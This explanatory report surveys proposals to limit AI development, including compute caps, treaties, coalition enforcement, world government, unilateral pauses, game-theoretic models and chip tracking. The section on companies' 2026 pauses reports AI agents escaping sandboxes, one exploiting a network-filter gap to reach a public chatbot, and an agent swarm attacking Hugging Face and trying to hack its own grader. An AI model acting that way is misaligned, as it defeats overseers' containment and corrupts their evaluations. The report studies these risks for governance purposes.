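# Enforcing limits on AI: compute restrictions, military force, world government and restraint by one country

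## What is being proposed?

Limits on AI development are rules that would stop companies or states from building AI systems above a certain level of capability, or slow their progress toward it. The most detailed proposals limit computing power, because developers need enormous amounts of it to build the most capable systems. The proposals differ mainly in who would impose the limit, and on whom. A company can adopt a limit for itself, and states can agree on one by treaty. Some advocates want a coalition that would enforce the limit even on unwilling states, through sanctions and, as a last resort, force, and a few writers propose a world authority.

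They go this far because they think the harm from AI could reach people far from where it is built. A country that bans a dangerous pesticide protects its own rivers and farm workers whatever its neighbours do, but a national ban on dangerous AI may not protect the country that passes it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the dangers, and both can cross borders. But these researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think humanity could probably survive such disasters. Their main fear is an AI far beyond human ability that escapes control and causes human extinction. If that can happen, a builder anywhere endangers everyone, and a law that covers only one country can't protect even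 the people who live there. "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries," they write.

That premise is disputed. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes the risks seriously but thinks careful developers can build AI safely. People who share his view have much less reason to want a worldwide ban, even a workable one.

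### The terms

*Compute* is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that companies such as Nvidia design for the arithmetic AI requires. Developers install these chips by the thousand in *data centres*, industrial buildings that can cover several football fields and need a lot of electricity and cooling. A *FLOP*, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

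A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until it performs well. Using the finished model takes further computation, called *inference*. A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the FLOP used in a training run or on the chips one party may hold. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the MIRI draft starts from the same number.

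*Superintelligence* here means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but other definitions are in use. Miotti's draft treaty defines it as AI that only has to perform better than human level in most domains, while the MIRI draft defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to relabel AI in general as "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). None of these definitions gives an inspector anything to measure before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it (FLOP).

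### Why compute?

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute, and skilled people to combine them. The standard version of the argument for regulating compute is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. They first argue that compute matters, because using more of it had reliably improved performance, and the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing about 350 million-fold in thirteen years.

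Compute is also physical, which makes large amounts of it hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, though a state might try to conceal one underground. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two users cannot have the same processing time, whereas an algorithm cannot be withdrawn once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds, but they have no comparable way to measure talent. The chips also come from very few suppliers. According to figures from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

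Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four of those properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of them.

A regulator would want to intervene at the training stage because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one system, which the regulator can look for. A single copy of a finished model runs on relatively few chips, and once thieves steal it or its makers publish it, nobody can find every computer that runs it.

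The scarcity of suppliers gives power to whoever controls them, but it doesn't settle who that should be. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats the argument about scarce suppliers, observes that a cloud company able to enforce a government's export ban could equally enforce rules that a community of users wrote for itself.

### One data centre, four arrangements

Suppose a state outside any agreement starts building a data centre for 100,000 H100 AI chips. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the chips alone would cost some $3.1 billion. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the full set would need almost 130 megawatts, not counting cooling. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations (FLOP) a second. At half that speed, the centre would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. In less than a day, it could match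 the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model of early 2025.

Other countries would need to act during construction, because once the chips are running, the state could exceed the proposed ceiling before they could organize a diplomatic response.

What other countries could do about it depends on which of four arrangements is in force:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whom it binds | What follows a refusal |
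|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | The company or country itself | Only itself | Nothing; rivals carry on |
| Agreement with mutual checks | The states that join | Those states | Outsiders miss the benefits; if a member cheats, the others may stop complying |
| Coalition with sanctions or force | The leading members | Members by consent, others by pressure | A chip embargo, sanctions, then sabotage or attack |
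| World government | A central authority | Every state and everyone in it | Police action, as for any other crime |

If the leading developer restrains only itself, others keep building. Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the company gave outside evaluators employee-like access without waiting for its rivals, and promises that it would stop building AI if it no longer believed this could be done safely. That promise does not bind other developers. A country that went further and refused to sell any chips to a state that was still building would be limiting another party as well as itself. Another objection concerns who has the right to decide. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone".

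Miotti's draft treaty would require its members to forbid training above the ceiling, declare where they keep large concentrations of chips, and negotiate terms for independent inspections. The state with the new data centre has not signed, so it has none of these duties. Members could take the matter to the UN Security Council, or they could make joining attractive. Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres, takes the second approach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that other countries that accept the rules get access to the resulting AI, data centres on their own soil and a share of the wealth. A government that wants its own superintelligence may still refuse. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired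 the bomb without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

Scher and colleagues think even a handful of exceptions would be too many, because they regard a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They expect that if the United States and China made a deal without worldwide enforcement, another developer would reach the frontier, probably within a couple of years. Their draft therefore bars non-members from owning or operating AI chips capable of contributing to superintelligence. An Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus, and non-members would have no vote at any stage. The state in the example would first be refused chips and the machines to make them. If it had a stockpile or a smuggling route, it would next face sanctions and visa bans, and then "other means" of disrupting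 the work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was blunter in 2023, when he urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Under a world government the example changes, because no state is outside the law. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some technologies could make global policing necessary for civilisation's survival. In this example, a central authority would license large data centres, send inspectors to the site and arrest officials who built without permission. The MIRI coalition is much looser, centralising a few functions and leaving much of the checking and enforcement to its members. A world government would still have to send soldiers if local authorities used theirs to resist the inspectors, though its law would treat this as suppressing a revolt rather than fighting a war.

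### Three meanings of "infeasible"

Critics call all four arrangements infeasible, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

Often they mean that nobody would adopt the limit. There was good evidence for this in September 2026. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, judged that Trump was not interested, that Congress was unlikely to act in time and that Beijing had rejected the idea. Financial interests are also an obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that roughly 40% of the US stock market has a stake in AI's success. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their agreement.

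Evidence about political will quickly goes out of date. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had just called for slower progress, and by the end of September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary safety accord. On 30 November OpenAI asked rival laboratories to agree on shared limits for superintelligence, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). These steps fall far short of a treaty, and a voluntary accord between American companies and their own government places no obligation on China. But they suggest that the forecast that nobody would adopt a treaty could prove wrong. Singer himself thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

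A second objection is that the limit would not work even if every country signed. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithms are much harder to monitor than chips, and that as they improve, developers can do more with any compute the inspectors have missed. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed for a given ability fall to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a job that now occupies 100,000 chips would need about 1,200. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model is in use, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines this weakness. The means of checking compliance are not ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing policies take the technical feasibility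 of compute controls for granted, and the AI company employees who petitioned for a slowdown in July wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The remaining meaning is that the limit would do more harm than good. Strictly, this is a question of desirability, which Carlsmith separates from feasibility. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, and that a badly designed version would give authoritarian regimes an advantage. Another danger is an "overhang", in which unused technical progress builds up and reaches an unprepared society all at once when the restraint ends. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but argue that an unrestrained race is worse in this respect because it could leave perhaps one to ten people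 in control of the most powerful technology in existence.

A proposal that solves one problem can make another worse. Restraint by one country is the easiest of the four proposals to adopt because no other country has to consent, but it does nothing about data centres elsewhere. A world government might be able to enforce limits on every chip on Earth, but states would have to give up their independence to create it, and nobody outside it could correct its abuses.

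Writers also mix these meanings in practice. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, because it applies only if those states would refuse to stop or would cheat. A treaty that bound them, and that others could reliably check, would answer that objection but not the other two.

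## Why is restraint by one country or company judged infeasible?

The usual objection to holding back alone is that if one developer stops, its rivals will carry on and eventually catch up. The cautious developer would then have less influence over how people build and use AI, and the world would be no safer, because someone else would have built the dangerous systems anyway. On this argument, a government or company that foresees this has no reason to stop, so none will.

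The argument that restraint by one actor is infeasible is stronger for companies than for countries. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A firm that stopped would soon fall behind firms in the same city. A research centre at Fudan University reports that Anthropic, when proposing a joint pause by the leading laboratories, added that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish much less. By contrast, a government can bind every firm on its territory at once, which leaves only foreign rivals. Axios found in July 2026 that American laboratories and policymakers feared a slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead.

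### Rivals that copy the leader

So far, rivals have mostly continued developing their models. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model the day before Anthropic announced a delay to its next model in November 2026. This suggests that restraint might not work, whoever adopts it.

But rivals' progress depends partly on the leader's. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. According to the paper, Chinese companies would advance more slowly because they would have less to copy. They currently *distil* American models, which means that they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they use algorithms that Americans discovered.

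The same forecasters point out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state. If the United States races ahead anyway, China could steal the models and have the same abilities almost at once. A country that slowed down and spent the time on security might end up with a longer lead. This possibility weakens the premise that rivals will simply continue, though it depends on the security work succeeding.

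### How long can a leader stand still?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around these estimates. It measures AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a leader at full speed puts half its compute into research on more capable models and crosses the scale in 18 months. The first half takes about 15 months and the second only three, because better models speed up the research and the stock of chips keeps growing.

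The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls *diffusion*:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower has more to copy the further behind it is, and nothing left to copy once it catches up.

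Suppose the leader halts when it is ahead by a gap G, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed a. The gap then shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Own research removes the same amount every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u measures how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, relative to its own research, when the leader halts. A follower that copied nothing would take exactly as long to catch up as it was behind, so a six-month lead would last six months. The more a follower depends on copying, the longer it takes to catch up, because copying yields less as the gap narrows.

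Suppose the leader is six months' progress ahead, both sides move at the same speed until the leader halts, and the follower catches up twelve months later. The formula then gives a u of about 3.9, which means that before the halt diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress and its own research 20%. Diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower covers a little over two thirds of the distance in the first six months after the halt, but the rest takes another six because there is much less left to copy. When it draws level, it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

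Gan took both the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, and used the formula to work out how much copying they imply. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead 58%. Nobody has measured the true share. It matters because a follower that relied wholly on its own research would catch up in six months rather than twelve, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

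A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed ν (nu), the gap moves toward (ν − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes if ν is at least a. Otherwise it eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. In the worked example, the leader could cut its speed by four fifths and stay in front indefinitely.

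A leader that dropped to half speed would stay ahead, but the time it could stop completely without losing its lead would gradually shrink from twelve months to just under seven. Slowing down now therefore leaves less time to halt later, when the models are more dangerous.

In the fuller version of the model, where research accelerates, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its compute on capability research to keep its lead, compared with 50% at full speed. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, and Gan assumes that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its speed, so the leader can cut its compute deeply and still move fast enough to stay ahead.

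The objection that rivals would catch up is right about a permanent halt, but it is much weaker against a pause of a few months or against a slowdown.

### What would the leader lose?

A cautious country might lose its lead and then its influence. Restraint could therefore do harm even if it worked as planned, by leaving the wrong people in charge. Amodei relies on this premise when he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy supplies and alliances also decide what a country can do.

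Gan's figures add a reason to doubt the argument. If the leader stood still for 36 months, the follower would pass it, but the leader would still reach the end of the scale first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and once in front it would have nobody to copy. Losing the lead for a while would matter only if a country could do something decisive with a temporary advantage. It might be able to, for instance by disabling its rival's data centres, but anyone making the argument needs to specify what the country would do.

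Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is to influence other companies through a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and others copy them. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

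Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that admission to argue the opposite. By competing for the lead, Anthropic pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and Amodei himself says a company can still set an example from second place. Customers and investors might also punish a slower company, but there was little sign of this when Anthropic announced its delay and its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the delay was short.

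### Would the world be any safer?

Whether restraint is worth any sacrifice depends on the premise that total risk stays the same. In Gan's model, risk comes from using powerful AI and from training even more powerful models whose properties are still unknown. Safety research reduces both risks from then on, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts later risk to about 36% of what it would have been. A leader that pauses can move chips from capability research to safety research and restart with better knowledge.

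The results depend heavily on what happens when the first country reaches the end of the scale. In the main version, neither country poses a danger after that, perhaps because the first uses its AI to prevent the other from causing a catastrophe. In the alternative, the follower still finishes its own development, with the risk that involves.

| What happens | Catastrophe risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Catastrophe risk if the follower also finishes |
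|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% | not given |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| The leader alone pauses for 12 months and uses its chips to serve customers | 71% | 96% |

In the main version, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk almost as much as a joint pause of the same length, though a joint pause can last longer because neither side is catching up. This result contradicts the view that restraint by one country achieves nothing. Its most obvious weakness is the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. Without that assumption, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and the view that it achieves nothing is close to right.

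If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the figure falls from 94% to 47%, even when both countries finish. It is therefore important for a cautious leader to publish what it learns about safety and keep secret what it learns about making models more capable.

Gan says that all of these inputs are illustrative. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk from an unrestrained leader and the judgement that careful regulation could reduce that risk to 40% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause would produce the 40%. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research is worth this much and provides no independent evidence for it. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best pause by the leader alone still leaves a 49% risk.

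The model can be used to compare different kinds of restraint, and the results give the objectors some unexpected support. A rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk gets too high lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. This happens because the leader slows late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up with a very powerful and less carefully built system. A rule that researchers may use only models from some months earlier raises the global risk to 87% for the same reason. If the leader halves the rate of diffusion through better security, it can pause for about 15 months, and the risk falls to 18%.

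### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game?

A government might accept that a pause would help the world and still refuse to be the one that pauses. Game theorists usually explain this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. Gan uses the following payoffs, with the leader's first in each pair:

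| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4. The countries split control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A country that advances alone therefore has an 80% chance of receiving the full value of 5, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

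If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Advancing is better in both cases, and the follower faces the same choice. So both advance and get 1.0 each, although they would have got 2.5 each if both had paused.

The result changes if governments fear AI more. Suppose they think one country racing alone is as dangerous as two, with a 40% chance of catastrophe either way. Advancing alone is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, which is less than the 2.5 from a joint pause. A country that waits while its rival advances gets only 0.4, so it would still rather race than be the only one to stop. This is a *coordination game*, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. With these numbers, a government should pause if it is more than two-thirds confident that its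 rival will. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were certain its rival would pause, so a pause requires some way to make cheating unattractive.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats the problem as a coordination game and argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. A government that feared a race enough might even prefer to stop alone. Gan finds that if a race carried the 80% risk from the takeoff model, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than restart in response to a rival's secret advance.

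Which game governments are in therefore depends on what they believe about the danger. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China has to be "properly scared" before a slowdown can work. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in September 2026 President Trump considered the fears overblown and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though he had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. While leaders think like this, the prisoner's dilemma is probably the better description, and the prediction that no government will pause alone holds. But that prediction depends on their present beliefs, which could change after a serious accident.

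### What companies did in 2026

Companies have restrained themselves more than the argument implies. OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in three months. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which developers test a model. According to Kahn (2026), this pause lasted two weeks. Condon dates the halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed a cyberattack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

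The September pause followed a smaller escape. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Beijing Business Today, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent on a search task found a gap in the sandbox's network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its latest models, while ChatGPT continued as normal. It abandoned the training run involved and warned that it might have to pause again. Three days later it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

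Anthropic delayed training its next model without being forced to by an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had put off *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment with human intentions and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief would need to copy it. Constantin adds that Anthropic may extend the delay beyond January and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one.

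Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think their model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay and will improve the run when it comes.

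The 14-day wait could have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks in reaching AI that can do all AI research, and about four weeks in reaching AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

These cases show that a company will sometimes hold back alone, but they don't show whether a company that holds back for long will lose its place, because none of these companies has tried. A delay of two or six weeks is well within one laboratory's lead over the next, and a company might reasonably choose it for its own benefit if it feared another escape or theft.

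### Pacing without pausing

In two essays, Amodei tries to find a position between racing and stopping. In September, he wrote that two developments had persuaded him to call for slower progress. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development markedly since the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

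He did not support a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He uses *pacing* to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it is.

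His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic has begun to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states, as far as they can check compliance.

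In November he repeated that stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" developers must slow down enough to steer safely. He also asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the meantime, he wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports.

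The position is more consistent than it may look. A short wait imposed on every American company does not change their order, so it avoids the strongest form of the argument against acting alone, and the lead over China leaves the country some room for delay. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that the proposed law would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's own 14-day version by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gan's finding about older models also suggests that a rule of this kind can raise global risk when a rival ignores it, though Gan modelled a lag of months rather than days.

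Others reject the compromise itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car, not just slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

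Lifland disagrees with Amodei but accepts that restraint by a single country cannot be the whole answer. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He still wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious and to give negotiators time to seek a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

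A government gives up much less with a conditional pause of this kind than with a permanent one, so the conditional pause is easier to adopt. The AI Futures Project suggests similarly tightening a domestic risk limit if China regulates and relaxing it if China accelerates. A visible pause can give the other side the confidence to stop if the two are in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only shows the rival that this is a good moment to advance.

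China may also not read the signal as Americans intend it. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A leading country that pauses but keeps its chip restrictions could easily seem to be trying to freeze its advantage.

A joint pause by AI companies has so far only been discussed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, and that agreement might be hard to reach. The AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments that all sides trust could help. Companies could then take small steps and watch whether others matched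 them, as players can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The group calls this arrangement very fragile, because one company breaking away could restart the race.

A country that plans to pause and then resume also has to know when to restart. If China would need twelve months to catch up, the United States would have time to notice its progress and resume. But if Chinese laboratories depend less on copying than the forecasters believe, the American lead could be gone in about six months, and the United States would have to detect this from outside.

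## Can computing power be counted, located and capped?

A country that pauses while watching its rival needs to know how many AI chips the rival has and what they are being used for. A coalition enforcing a worldwide ceiling would need to know the same about everyone. Chips are easiest to count during manufacturing, because most of them pass through a few factories, and harder to track once buyers have them.

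### From factory to data centre

An inspector could begin with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and follow them to the chip factories. The most important factories belong to TSMC, which makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues think probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Two or three companies dominate that market. A packaging plant then joins the processor to the memory, and other firms test the result and build it into servers.

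The MIRI draft would start the count at fabrication and follow each chip through these steps until it reached a registered data centre. Inspectors could tell AI chips from the phone processors made on some of the same production lines, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft would also allow a limit on the world's yearly output, so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw.

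Watching Nvidia alone would no longer be enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as the previous quarter's shipments. Researchers usually count chips in *H100-equivalents* because chips differ widely in speed.

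The buyers are concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

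Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which relies mainly on company revenue and analysts' reports, covers who owns the chips but not where they are. A new treaty body would start with a fair idea of the world total, but its inspectors would still have to find the sites.

Most AI chips should be easy to find. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who advocates a treaty, estimates that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Nobody has carried out a census to check this estimate.

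Even if it is right, the other 1% would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, since Google's share implies a world total of about 20 million. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They want governments to track down chips already sold as well as new ones, even though new chips quickly outnumber old ones. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

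A count of computing power can leave out ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that a single H100 costs far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop, so neither contains a comparable chip. Hundreds of small chips wired together are a poor substitute because communication between them is delayed and their memory is limited.

### How quickly could a small site reach the ceiling?

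The MIRI draft would allow training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban anything larger. Many existing models were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a separate rule would limit any further training of those models to 10^23 FLOP.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose each H100 manages 40% of its top speed at 16-bit precision, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would then reach the ceiling in

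10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 29,000 days.

A thousand chips would reach the threshold in a month. Scher and colleagues more cautiously assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, and run at half of top speed. A thousand chips would then need only 12 days. Inspectors should plan for the faster rate, since a developer in a hurry would aim for it.

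| H100s at the site | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 a second | Time at MIRI's faster rate | Draft's target for registering sites of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

For all but the largest sites, the target detection time is just short of the time a site of that size would need to reach the ceiling, so inspectors have almost no room for delay. If they needed three weeks instead of ten days to find a cluster of 1,000 chips, it could already have reached the ceiling. Intelligence agencies mostly know about the largest sites already.

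That is also about the size at which detection becomes doubtful. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, because satellites can see the buildings, substations and waste heat. They call 1,000 chips "unclear" and expect serious difficulty below 100. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses.

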